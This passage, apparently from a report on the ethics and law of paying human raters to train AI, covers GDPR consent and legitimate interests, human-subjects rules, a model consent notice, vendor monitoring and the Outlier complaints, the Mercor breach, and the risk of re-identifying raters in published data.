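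The Council's version, described in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), would add an Article 88bis stating that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Many already do, but the legality is disputed. Member states had opposed the article in April, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In September, industry groups complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the latest draft mentioned the idea only in a recital (part of the explanatory preamble), leaving businesses without the certainty they needed. The Council restored the article a month later.

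Cornelißen says the new article would still require the company to weigh its interest against the person's, because that test is part of legitimate interests. But the privacy group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that the article in effect presumes the company's interest prevails, and that the safeguards it mentions would apply even without it. If noyb is right, a rater's objection would be almost the only check left on reuse.

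The Council would also tolerate special-category data that end up in training data incidentally, such as the nurse's mention of her religion. If Juniper found such data, it would have to delete them or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception wouldn't cover a questionnaire that asks about religion.

The Council would also keep the definition of personal data but add that pseudonymized data are not personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. Juniper's lab, which sees only rater codes, might try to use this to escape the GDPR. The argument looks weak, because the lab decides what the vendor collects, and raters' written explanations can reveal who they are. The EU's highest court has already ruled, in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), that the organization collecting the data must tell people who will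 receive their data, even if the recipient can't identify anyone.

### When raters count as human subjects

In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule governs federally funded research on people. An institutional review board (IRB) checks the risks and usually requires informed consent, although many low-risk surveys are exempt from full review. Many universities apply similar rules to all their research. The Common Rule mostly does not apply to private labs using their own money.

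The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual *about whom* a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them or from identifiable private records. A rater who marks which of two summaries is more accurate is giving information about the summaries, but if the researcher then asks whether older raters prefer longer summaries, the information is about the raters.

In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue that this definition leaves gaps. Its drafters didn't anticipate online crowdwork, and a labeling task can harm workers even if nobody is studying them, for instance by showing them violent text. Shmueli and colleagues want researchers to judge tasks by respect for persons, beneficence and justice, the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, which underlies the American rules.

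*Resolving the Human-Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, by Kaushik, Lipton and London, examines what it means for research data to be "about" a person. It rejects both the view that all crowdworkers are human subjects and the view that they almost never are. Someone who only labels pictures of cats is a worker, and an ethics board can add little to the protections labor law should already provide. But machine learning researchers often collect data first and choose their questions later, so the same person can become a human subject after the work is finished.

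They also identify a loophole. Suppose Juniper's lab collects judgments to train a model and publishes them with rater codes and ages. A university team then downloads the file and studies how older and younger raters differ. The lab can avoid review because its project wasn't about the raters. The university team can avoid it because it never interacted with the raters and its file has no names. A single team doing both studies would probably have needed review.

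Kaushik and colleagues are right about what the rule covers, but Shmueli and colleagues make a good case that it covers too little. Juniper's lab can't settle that dispute, but it can pay an independent ethics board to review the group comparison and the planned release. The review would be worth doing before the first rater starts, because the board's findings affect what the raters must be told.

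### Uses that raters don't know about

Raters may object to a later use even if it reveals nothing about them. In 2019 Lee Fang reported in *The Intercept* that Google had used crowdworkers on the platform Figure Eight to label images for Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. The workers apparently had no way of knowing what the labels were for. Some people would refuse to do even ordinary work, such as drawing boxes around cars, for the military.

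A lab can promise not to train a targeting system on its raters' judgments, but it is harder to promise that no army will ever use a general chatbot trained on those judgments. To be honest with raters, the lab should tell them which systems it will train directly and that customers may use the finished models in other ways.

Raters need a separate promise about resale, because a vendor that owns the rights in their judgments may be able to sell them to a second lab that the raters have never heard of. Research data can similarly move from a university into a product. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) advise in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* that nothing derived from data accessed for research should be used outside research.

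Raters may also be training a system that will replace them. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* describes software that Meta installed on its American staff's laptops to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take periodic screenshots. Meta uses the recordings to train AI agents for office work, and the staff can't opt out.

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) tested whether people become less willing to contribute when they know their work can train AI. The researchers showed 1,039 American workers one of two short videos about AI at work, only one of which explained that companies can train AI on recordings of employees. People who saw that explanation scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share their know-how with their employer. The participants also took paid surveys on Prolific, so the researchers asked if their answers could help train an AI that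 answers surveys. Most people in both groups agreed, and the explanation reduced agreement by only about 3%. Those who saw it wanted about $13 (25%) more to take a longer survey that would train such a system, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap shrank to $4 when the researchers mentioned that they might use cheaper participants.

Cullen and colleagues' preliminary paper also includes a model of why individual consent gives workers so little bargaining power. A worker produces output θ and receives a share γ of it. If the firm trains an AI that can produce α alone, the two sides can bargain only over what the worker adds:

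later wage = γ × max(θ − α, 0)

With θ = 100 and γ = 0.5, the wage is 50, and an AI that produces 60 cuts it to 20. Letting each worker sell or withhold their own data, which 70% of the workers who saw the explanation favored, would help little if their data are close substitutes. The firm would then lose almost nothing when one person refused, so it would have no reason to pay that person much. In the model, workers share in the gains if they decide together. The model fits raters well because labs deliberately buy similar judgments from many people. Raters can learn about the risk of replacement from a consent form and decline the work, but they probably need collective bargaining to get a better price for it.

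### Broad, tiered and renewed consent

Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research, have dealt with unknown future uses for decades, mainly in three ways. With broad consent, a donor agrees once to a wide range of later research. With tiered consent, the donor says yes or no to each category of use, such as academic research or public release. With renewed consent, the biobank asks the donor again when a new use comes up.

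Garrison, Sathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed 48 American studies in *A Systematic Literature Review of Individuals' Perspectives on Broad Consent and Data Sharing in the United States*. People often preferred broad consent, particularly when it was the only option or samples were de-identified, though many objected to it. They were less willing to share data with drug companies.

Offering tiered consent doesn't seem to make people less willing to take part. In *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research*, Sanderson, Brothers and colleagues (2017) described a biobank to 13,000 patients and randomly varied the type of consent. About 66% said they would take part, whether the consent was broad or tiered.

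However, a trial with real decisions suggests that people do care about the choice. For *To Share or Not to Share*, McGuire, Oliver and colleagues (2011) gave people joining genome studies one of three consent forms that offered different amounts of choice over data sharing. At first, 83.9% allowed public release of their data. When the researchers later explained all the options and let people change their minds, this fell to 53.1%, while 33.1% chose restricted access and 13.7% chose no sharing. About three in ten people had apparently agreed to public release without wanting it. Only one person left a genome study over the issue.

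Going back to people for consent to a new use can also work. *Glad You Asked* (Ludman, Fullerton and colleagues, 2010) describes a case in which researchers asked 1,340 study participants for permission to put their data in a federal database, and 86% agreed. In a later survey of 365 people who had agreed, 90% said it was important to have been asked.

These studies probably overstate how willing raters would be to consent to future uses. Biobank donors give samples for medical research, often to a hospital they trust, while raters work for a company that may not tell them its name. Raters are also harder to reach for renewed consent because they change email addresses and leave platforms. I would not call any one approach sufficient for Juniper. It makes more sense to combine tiered consent for the uses the lab can foresee with a new request for any others, counting silence as a no.

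### Withdrawing after the model is trained

Raters can withdraw GDPR consent at any time, and the lab must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The lab's use of the data before the withdrawal stays lawful, but according to the EDPB the lab must then stop that use, and must delete the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping them.

Deleting rows from a dataset is easy. Each Juniper rater contributed 800 of 1.2 million judgments, or 0.07%, and the lab can leave them out of every later training run. It can also retrain the reward model without them, which takes much less computation than retraining the chatbot. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a way to reduce the computation further by dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. If Juniper split its raters into ten groups, it would need to retrain only one of the ten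 models when a rater withdrew.

The chatbot itself is harder to change, because it has already learned from the old reward model's scores. Retraining it to remove 0.07% of the judgments would be expensive and probably make no noticeable difference. Raters' written explanations pose a greater privacy risk than their clicks, because a model can memorize text and repeat it. In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators can order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

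If a rater withdraws consent after a dataset is published, the lab can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The lab should therefore wait before publishing, perhaps for 60 days after the work ends, so that raters have time to change their minds before their data is released.

### Feedback from chatbot users

People who rate a chatbot's replies as users usually agree through account settings and terms of service. The labs revise these often. The versions for personal accounts in late 2025 were:

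| Lab | Use of chats for training | How long the lab kept chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On unless the user turned it off | Until the user deleted them, then normally up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | User's choice, with the switch preset to "on" | Up to five years if on, 30 days if off |
| Google | On by default for adults | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers had seen |

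Business accounts were generally excluded from training by default.

Under OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's terms, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down could override a user's choice to opt out of training. OpenAI said in its help pages that it might then train on the entire conversation. Someone who discusses a divorce for an hour and then presses thumbs-up on a recipe in the same chat may not expect to send the company the whole conversation.

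A data-sharing setting that is on by default would not count as consent under the GDPR, so in Europe a lab using one needs another legal basis, which in practice is legitimate interests. A better design would ask users, when they rate a reply, whether to send only that reply or the whole chat, with only the reply selected by default.

### Files from past jobs

According to RTÉ, OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real files from current and past jobs, including documents, presentations, spreadsheets and code, through the training data company Handshake AI. *WIRED* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first.

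A contractor can agree only on their own behalf. In the United States, an employer normally owns what staff produce as part of their job, so a former analyst usually has no right to license an old spreadsheet. The file may also contain trade secrets the analyst promised to protect and details of customers who don't know about the project. If the lab receives those details, it may become a controller with duties toward the customers, including telling them it has their data.

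Removing names protects the customers more than it protects the former employer, because a pricing formula is still a trade secret without names. The contractor is also in a poor position to judge what is confidential, and has a financial incentive to upload. A contract that makes the contractor responsible for any breach puts the legal risk on the person with the least money.

The lab could instead accept only files that the contractor owns or has written permission to share. It could also pay for new files to be made. For example, an accountant can build a realistic set of books for an invented bakery, with the kinds of errors real clients make. This costs more per file but doesn't require anyone else's permission.

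### A consent notice for Juniper

The notice below calls the lab Larkfield and the vendor Quillwork.

> **Project Juniper: how we use your work**
>
> 1. Larkfield, a chatbot company in California, decides what this project collects. Quillwork hires and pays you.
> 2. You will compare pairs of answers and explain each choice in a sentence. About one pair in twenty deals with suicide, abuse or violence.
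> 3. Larkfield will use your choices and explanations, without your name, to train and test this chatbot and later versions. It relies on its legitimate interest in improving the chatbot, not on your consent. You can object at any time, and Larkfield will leave your work out of future training.
> 4. Later versions may be able to do some of the work you do now, including this job.
> 5. Larkfield will not sell your judgments or use them to train systems built for weapons or surveillance. Its customers may use the finished chatbot in ways it doesn't control.
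> 6. Please answer yes or no to each of these:
>    - Larkfield may use my age band, my gender and whether English is my first language to study whether groups prefer different answers.
>    - Larkfield may publish my choices, without my name or explanations, for outside researchers.
>    - Quillwork may contact me about new uses. If I don't reply, my answer to the new use is no.
> 7. Your answers will not affect your pay or your chance of more work. The people who assign and check your work can't see them.
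> 8. You can change your answers on this page at any time. If you change a yes to a no, Larkfield will stop that use and delete the data it kept for it. It can't undo past training or recall published data.

Clause 1 names the controller, so that raters know whom to hold responsible. Clause 2 covers ethical consent to the work itself. Clause 3 gives the legal basis for the main use without presenting it as optional, though its promise to honor every objection goes further than the GDPR requires.

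Clauses 4 and 5 cover the uses most likely to make someone refuse the job. The lab should include the promise in clause 5 only if its contracts with Quillwork and any later buyer of the data repeat it. Clause 6 contains the tiers, with no box ticked in advance, and its last option sets up renewed consent.

Clause 7 gives the Nairobi employees a realistic chance to say no, so it has to be true. Quillwork should store the answers where supervisors can't open them, and an auditor should check whether people who refused received as much work as people who agreed. Clause 8 describes the limits on withdrawing consent, so people can know them before they decide.

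The notice doesn't cover copyright, which belongs in the work contract, or identity checks and screenshots, which need a separate notice. Quillwork should translate the notice and test it with about ten raters in each country, asking questions such as "Can Larkfield publish your choices if you tick no?" If several raters get an answer wrong, Quillwork should rewrite the relevant clause.

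## Checking identity, monitoring work and storing the records

The consent notice for Juniper doesn't mention identity checks or screenshots. Quillwork, the project's vendor, compares each rater's passport with a selfie and captures their screen every ten minutes. Vendors have good reasons to check who is doing the work and how, but the resulting files can include a rater's face, passport and hundreds of screenshots from their home computer. In March 2026, hackers downloaded personal data from another vendor, Mercor.

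### Why vendors check raters and watch them work

Vendors pay different rates in different countries, which makes a European or American account worth buying. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for raters. A man with a Kenyan phone number tried to open an account in the name of a supposed Spanish resident. He used a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from a home in Spain, and said he prepared ten such accounts a day for work. Another seller took $100 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then demanded $50 more and never delivered the account.

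Owners also rent accounts out. The reporters offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work, and spoke to six interested people, all from Kenya. At $35 an hour, that share is $14, several times what Kenyan raters have earned on official contracts. One of the six said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so its checks evidently catch some of these accounts. Most of the evidence is sellers' own claims, which show that a market exists but not how big it is.

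Account trading also distorts comparisons between countries. If people in Kenya secretly worked one in ten of Juniper's German accounts, a true gap of ten points between the two countries would appear as nine. A passport check at sign-up does little to stop account renting, because the owner passes it and then shares the password. Repeated selfie checks make renting harder, though a cooperating owner can take those selfies too.

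In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up on summarization, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated about 30% when workers had no instructions about using a model. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling paste, cut that rate by about half. A chatbot can write a summary from start to finish, so these rates may not hold for raters who choose between two answers, but they suggest that AI use is a risk for Juniper's written explanations.

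Vendors also need to protect clients' confidential information, since raters may see unreleased models or real users' chats. Monitoring is an imperfect way to do this because a screenshot of a confidential task creates another copy of that information. Vendors that pay by the hour also want to check the hours worked.

Monitoring is common across online platform work. In a European survey by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, 53% of online platform workers faced screenshots or keystroke logging, and 67% had their messages monitored. Screen monitoring affected 57% of workers aged 18–34 but 38% of those aged 50–65.

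### The complaints against Outlier

The privacy group noyb announced five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, dated October 27, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). It worked with the French association Intérêt à Agir and two research groups, DiPLab and Reversing.Works. noyb says Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, but each complaint concerns only one of them.

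Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that two complaints went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the four could reach different conclusions. The complaints cover trackers, face checks and requests for data.

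noyb alleges that trackers follow raters while they work. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Reuters, gives a figure of up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of an entire work session.

This technique, session replay, needs no camera or screen sharing. A script on the web page first saves the page's layout. It then logs each change, such as a scroll, a click or a typed letter, with the time it happened, and sends the log to a server in small batches. Software on the server rebuilds the page and plays the changes back in order. The script records only the pages it runs on, so it would miss a private email in another tab, but it can record a sentence the rater typed and then deleted.

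EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that noyb's French complaint alleges a tool called Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input. The Dutch complaint relies on a record of one worker's network traffic from May 22, 2026, with connections to Fullstory, LinkedIn, Google and four other services. Unlike session replay, advertising trackers let a company such as LinkedIn or TikTok see that a particular browser has opened a particular page. The company may be able to match that visit to a user's profile.

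The complaints about face checks concern Persona, a company that verifies identities. Raters have to send it identity documents and a video of their face. noyb calls these checks invasive, says Outlier repeats them without explanation, and argues that they break the GDPR's rules on biometric data. It also alleges that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no answer.

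noyb wants regulators to look at how Outlier assigns tasks, too. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for DiPLab, told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That is one task every seven minutes, with no sleep. If his account is right, Outlier was paying people to rush while monitoring them for shortcuts.

### Scale AI's reply and its own documents

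Scale AI rejected the allegations on October 28 as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it monitors work to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) confirms part of what noyb describes. Under the policy, the company and its contractors may collect selfies, face videos and images of identity documents at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". They may also compute measurements of the face and keep them for up to two years after the person last uses the service. The company shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. The policy leaves little doubt that Outlier uses repeated face checks and some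 kind of advertising trackers, but it does not confirm session replay.

The face checks are fairly new, at least in Outlier's written policy. The July 2024 version of its *Privacy Policy* (2023) mentioned government identity documents "in certain instances" but not Persona or face measurements.

Screen monitoring has its own notice, dated August 19, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, describes its terms:

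| Question | Scale AI's terms |
|---|---|
| How often? | About one image a minute on monitored projects, and sometimes video |
| What can it capture? | Other tabs, notifications, private content and other people's information, but no webcam, microphone or off-screen keystrokes |
| How long does Scale AI keep it? | Images for 7 days unless it selects them for an investigation; video for 90 days, with exceptions |
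| What can follow? | Suspension or withheld pay after an automated detection, in severe cases from one image |
| Can a rater refuse? | Yes, but without starting or continuing paid sessions on those projects |

Raters switch on this tool themselves, and those who refuse can still work on unmonitored projects. That alternative is reasonable only if Outlier has such projects to offer them.

Scale AI emphasizes consent in its public reply, but the notice gives legitimate interests, not consent, as its GDPR basis for screen monitoring. The browser asks raters for permission to share their screens, which lets the software run, but Scale AI doesn't count this as legal consent. It may be using "consent" loosely in public. Because the legal basis is legitimate interests, raters can object to the monitoring but have no consent to withdraw.

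Legitimate interests is an even weaker basis for identity checks and trackers. Scale AI's policy lists it as the basis for identity checks, but a face template also needs one of the GDPR's extra conditions for special-category data, most plausibly explicit consent. Scale AI may ask for that on a separate screen. If so, raters need another way to prove who they are, and Scale AI promises one only "under certain circumstances". The EU's ePrivacy Directive normally requires consent before a website stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. An advertising tracker on a page of rating tasks is unlikely to qualify for that exception.

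No regulator had established any wrongdoing by November 3, according to Popular AI, and cases like these often take years. An earlier French decision gives some idea of how regulators might reason. In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance of its staff, which included continuous filming, regular screenshots and software that counted time without keyboard or mouse activity. CNIL objected that screenshots could capture private emails and passwords. Those employees worked in an office, and a screenshot of someone's own computer at home seems likely to capture more private material.

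### Nine monitoring products under test

A vendor that buys monitoring software may send raters' data to companies that neither the vendor nor the raters have heard of. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data*, which Northeastern University published in May 2026, describes how researchers used nine products and recorded where the data went. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* lists the products, which include Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work.

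All nine products shared identifying details, such as names and email addresses, with outside companies during a single session. The researchers counted 121 instances, 76 of which involved managers' details. Each product also sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses and pages visited, to between 14 and 54 outside domains, 145 in total. Three of the products could track a worker's precise location even when the app was running in the background.

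Some of the outside companies provide routine services, such as Stripe, which handles payments, and Intercom, which runs customer service chats. Others include Facebook and the advertising company AppLovin. The sample leaves out Insightful, the tool that plaintiffs say Mercor used, and Scale AI's own tool. The lack of disclosure is harder to excuse. Only two of the nine companies named the recipients in their public documents, and the researchers saw data going to others missing from those lists. An auditor therefore can't rely on a privacy policy and should record the network traffic from a test account, as the worker in the Dutch complaint did.

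### The Mercor breach

Mercor's security problem began with LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting programs to AI models. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in it that collected passwords and access keys. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the code was found and removed within hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. On April 2 Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

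Mercor's fullest account is its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to raters dated June 25. According to Mercor, an intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and March 30 and downloaded data, including the recipient's personal information. The public copy has a blank where each recipient's types of data would be listed. Mercor said it had emailed people in early April about an incident it was investigating, and it offered recipients 24 months of free credit monitoring.

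Lapsus$, an extortion gang that may have been working with TeamPCP, claimed much more, saying it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Its samples reportedly included internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI system. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims.

Contractors started suing Mercor before it had finished investigating the breach. Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes *Gill v. Mercor*, an April 1 case in which the plaintiff alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. By April 23, Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* lists claims such as negligence, breach of privacy and breach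 of an implied contract, and reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor.

The most detailed allegations are in *Ananthula v. Mercor*, a case from April 21 that the plaintiffs' law firm, Hausfeld, summarizes in *Mercor Data Breach*. The plaintiffs allege that the stolen material included recorded interviews, facial biometric data, background checks, bank details and screenshots that Insightful had taken on contractors' own devices. They cite reports that the stolen data consisted of 211 gigabytes of candidate records, about three terabytes of video and identity checks, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. If these figures are right, video and identity checks made up nearly three-quarters of the stolen data. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor used AI scoring to build profiles that the people profiled had no meaningful way to see or correct.

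Mercor has confirmed that an intruder took personal data, but the claims about what was taken and how much still come from hackers and plaintiffs. No court had ruled on the merits of any of the suits by late April. In a proposed class action, a judge must also decide whether a few named plaintiffs can represent everyone else whose data was taken.

### 87 days and 72 hours

Mercor's letter is dated 87 days after the intruder's last access. Under the GDPR, a controller must report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

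These two intervals measure different things. The 72-hour deadline is for telling regulators, and it starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, which may be well after the intrusion. Affected people have a separate right to be told "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high, with no fixed deadline. Mercor's email in early April did give raters some notice, even if the company apparently couldn't tell them which of their files were taken.

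If the GDPR covered some of the people affected, and Mercor knew by April 2 that the intruder had reached their data, its first report to a regulator would have been due by April 5, 81 days before the letter. Mercor said it needed time to work out whose data were affected, but that would not have extended the deadline, because the GDPR lets a controller report what it knows and add the rest later. According to the EDPB's guidance, a vendor with no office in the EU must notify the regulator in every member state where affected people live.

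Raters need early notice of a breach so they can respond to it. In April, they could read in the news that four terabytes of data had been stolen without knowing whether their own passports were included. Raters can change a stolen password, and credit monitoring can alert them to a loan in their name, but neither helps with a leaked interview video, because they can't change their face.

The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline for reporting a data breach from 72 hours to 96 and require a report only when the breach puts people at high risk. A company would still have to report losing a file of passports and bank details.

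### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, one of the strictest American laws on biometric data, protects any Juniper raters who live in Illinois. It requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting a scan of their face geometry, why, and for how long. The company also needs a written release, which people can sign electronically. It must publish a retention schedule and delete the scan once the scan has served its purpose, or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

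The law also forbids companies to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" biometric data. Scale AI's policy contains almost the same wording, probably taken from the law.

Companies take the law seriously because people can sue without proving that they lost money or suffered any other harm. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Until 2024, each scan could count as a separate violation, which made daily face checks extremely risky for employers, but an amendment now limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind. If ten Juniper raters lived in Illinois and Quillwork collected their face scans without a release, it could owe them between $10,000 and $50,000 in total.

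Illinois law gives workers less choice than the GDPR does, because an employer may make signing the release a condition of employment. Even an employee who knows exactly what the company will do with a face scan may have to accept it or look for another job.

### A proportionality test

Proportionality means that a check shouldn't intrude on raters more than its purpose justifies. Before switching on any monitoring, a vendor can write down its answers to four questions:

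1. **Purpose:** Which problem does this solve, and how common is it?
2. **Less intrusive option:** Would something milder work nearly as well?
3. **Retention:** How long does anyone need the record?
4. **Refusal:** What happens to a rater who says no?

The GDPR similarly requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Systematic monitoring of workers usually meets that condition. The Platform Work Directive also bans platforms from using certain kinds of data, as a later section explains.

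Quillwork has good reason to check raters' identities with selfies, because people do sell and rent accounts. But it doesn't need face scans for the 600 raters in its Nairobi office, where supervisors can see who is at each desk. For raters at home, it could check once at sign-up and again only when something changes, such as the country they log in from or the bank account they want paid. Most people would then take one selfie over twelve weeks instead of dozens.

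Selfie checks are acceptable if Quillwork limits what it stores and offers an alternative. It can delete the passport image as soon as the check is complete. It needs to keep one face template for later comparisons, but only until the rater leaves the project. Two years, the maximum in Scale AI's policy, is hard to justify for this purpose. Anyone who refuses the selfie check, or whose webcam is too poor for the software, should be able to show their passport to a staff member on a video call without losing work.

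**Minute-by-minute screenshots** serve several purposes but are poorly suited to most of them. They don't show who is typing or whether a rater is consulting a chatbot on a phone. They also produce a huge number of images. If each Juniper comparison takes six minutes, a rater works for 80 hours in total, and one screenshot a minute produces 4,800 images per rater and 7.2 million for the project. Quillwork's slower rate of one every ten minutes would still produce 720,000.

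With so many images, even a very accurate detector will accuse innocent people. Suppose it wrongly flags one innocent image in 10,000, independently each time. The chance that an honest rater gets at least one false alarm over 4,800 images is:

1 − 0.9999^4800 ≈ 38%

That would be about 570 of Juniper's 1,500 raters if all of them were honest. If a vendor can withhold pay after a single image, a person therefore needs to review that image first, and the rater needs a way to respond. Deleting ordinary images after seven days protects privacy, but it can also remove the ones that would clear a rater who learns of the accusation on day ten. Once a vendor accuses a rater, it should keep all images from that session until the dispute is over.

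Quillwork has less intrusive options. It can use control questions, read a sample of the written explanations, and measure active time only on the task page. If a client's material is so secret that someone must watch the screen, the vendor can provide a remote desktop and record that instead of the rater's own computer. Screenshots fail the test for Juniper, even at one every ten minutes. They make more sense on projects where they are the product, such as when raters demonstrate how to use a spreadsheet to teach an AI agent.

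**Keystroke logs.** Veselovsky and colleagues showed that keystroke data can help reveal pasted text. But Quillwork can count paste events and the characters pasted each time without storing which keys the rater pressed. It can also ask raters not to use AI and disable paste. Similar measures cut AI use by about half in the follow-up study. A rater could still retype a chatbot's answer, but Quillwork could detect this from a full log only by analyzing the rater's typing rhythm, which can itself identify them.

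European authorities have long been skeptical of keystroke logging. In a 2017 opinion on data at work, the EDPB's predecessor wrote that employers were very unlikely to be able to justify recording keystrokes and mouse movements on the basis of legitimate interests. That year, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer could not use keylogger evidence against an employee it had no concrete reason to suspect. Opinions on employees don't automatically apply to contractors, but the GDPR protects both. Full keystroke logs fail the test, and keeping them for less time would not change that because the intrusion is so serious.

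For Juniper, the test leads to the following schedule:

| Record | What Quillwork keeps | When it deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Passport image and selfie | The date and result of the check | Images on the day the check is complete |
| Face template | One per home-based rater, for later checks | When the rater leaves the project |
| Bank and tax details | What payment and tax law require | When the legal period ends |
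| Time on the task page | A total for each batch | 90 days after the last payment |
| Paste events | A count and the number of characters | 90 days after the last payment |
| Screenshots and keystrokes | Nothing | Not applicable |

The 90-day period is a judgment call. It gives raters time to dispute their pay, and Quillwork should extend it for anyone whose dispute is still open. Quillwork should also keep the face templates and bank details in separate systems with different access keys, so that one stolen key doesn't open both. An up-to-date list of the records it holds on each rater would help it tell people within days of a breach which of their records were exposed.

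## Estimating and reducing the risk that raters are identified

Larkfield, the lab behind Juniper, wants to publish its raters' judgments, and deleting passport scans on schedule does not protect those. Anyone who works out which rows of the published file belong to a particular rater learns everything that person chose, which can be dangerous. For example, Kenyan law makes sex between men a crime, so a Nairobi employee who kept preferring supportive answers to gay users' questions may not want a neighbor to know.

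Re-identification means working out who a person is from data that don't include their name. A rater can be identified through their rater code, an unusual combination of traits, the pattern of their choices or the wording of their explanations.

### Codes that lead to a name

Amazon gives each Mechanical Turk worker a 14-character ID, which people who post tasks receive along with the answers. Lease (2013) warned in *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* that the ID, which researchers had assumed revealed nothing, could expose some workers' identities and other private information. Amazon used the same ID for everything a person did on its site, so a web search for it often turned up product reviews and wish lists, and sometimes a name and photograph (UT Austin News, *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All*, 2013).

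The Verge's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers not as anonymous as they think* reports that researchers estimated half of Mechanical Turk's 500,000 workers had public profiles and about 30%, which would be about 150,000 people, showed a first and last name. Of 1,000 workers the researchers surveyed, 80% either thought people posting tasks couldn't see their real names or weren't sure.

Amazon's staff told Lease that they were unlikely to separate worker IDs from customer profiles and would probably educate workers instead. But in the 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues, 51.3% of workers knew about the IDs and hadn't changed their behavior. A worker can't get a new ID for each task, so whoever publishes the data has to remove the IDs.

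Some teams use a hash function to replace each ID with a random-looking string. This is a weak fix because the same ID always produces the same string. Anyone with a list of IDs from an older dataset can hash them and look for matches.

### Rare combinations of traits

Take a dataset the size of PRISM, with 1,500 raters born in 75 countries. Suppose it also gives each person's age in six bands, one of three genders, one of six ethnic groups and one of seven education levels. The number of possible combinations, or cells, is:

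6 × 3 × 6 × 7 × 75 = 56,700

That is an average of 0.026 raters per cell. If raters fell into cells at random, the chance that a given rater was alone in a cell would be (1 − 1/56,700)^1,499, or about 97%. Real people cluster in the common cells, so fewer would be alone. Still, most distinct sets of answers in the data that Fleisig and colleagues used belonged to only one rater.

With three age bands and four regions, there are only 12 cells and an average of 125 raters in each. That sounds safe, but the average doesn't show how small the smallest cell is. Juniper's raters might divide up like this:

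| Country | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 430 | 168 | 2 |
| Philippines | 235 | 158 | 7 |
| Germany | 96 | 142 | 12 |
| United States | 31 | 150 | 69 |

The cells still average 125 people, but anyone in the Nairobi office could probably name both Kenyans over 50. Either of them could also find the other's row by ruling out their own. Adding gender and whether English is the rater's first language would split the 12 cells into at least 48, so more people would be the only person in their cell.

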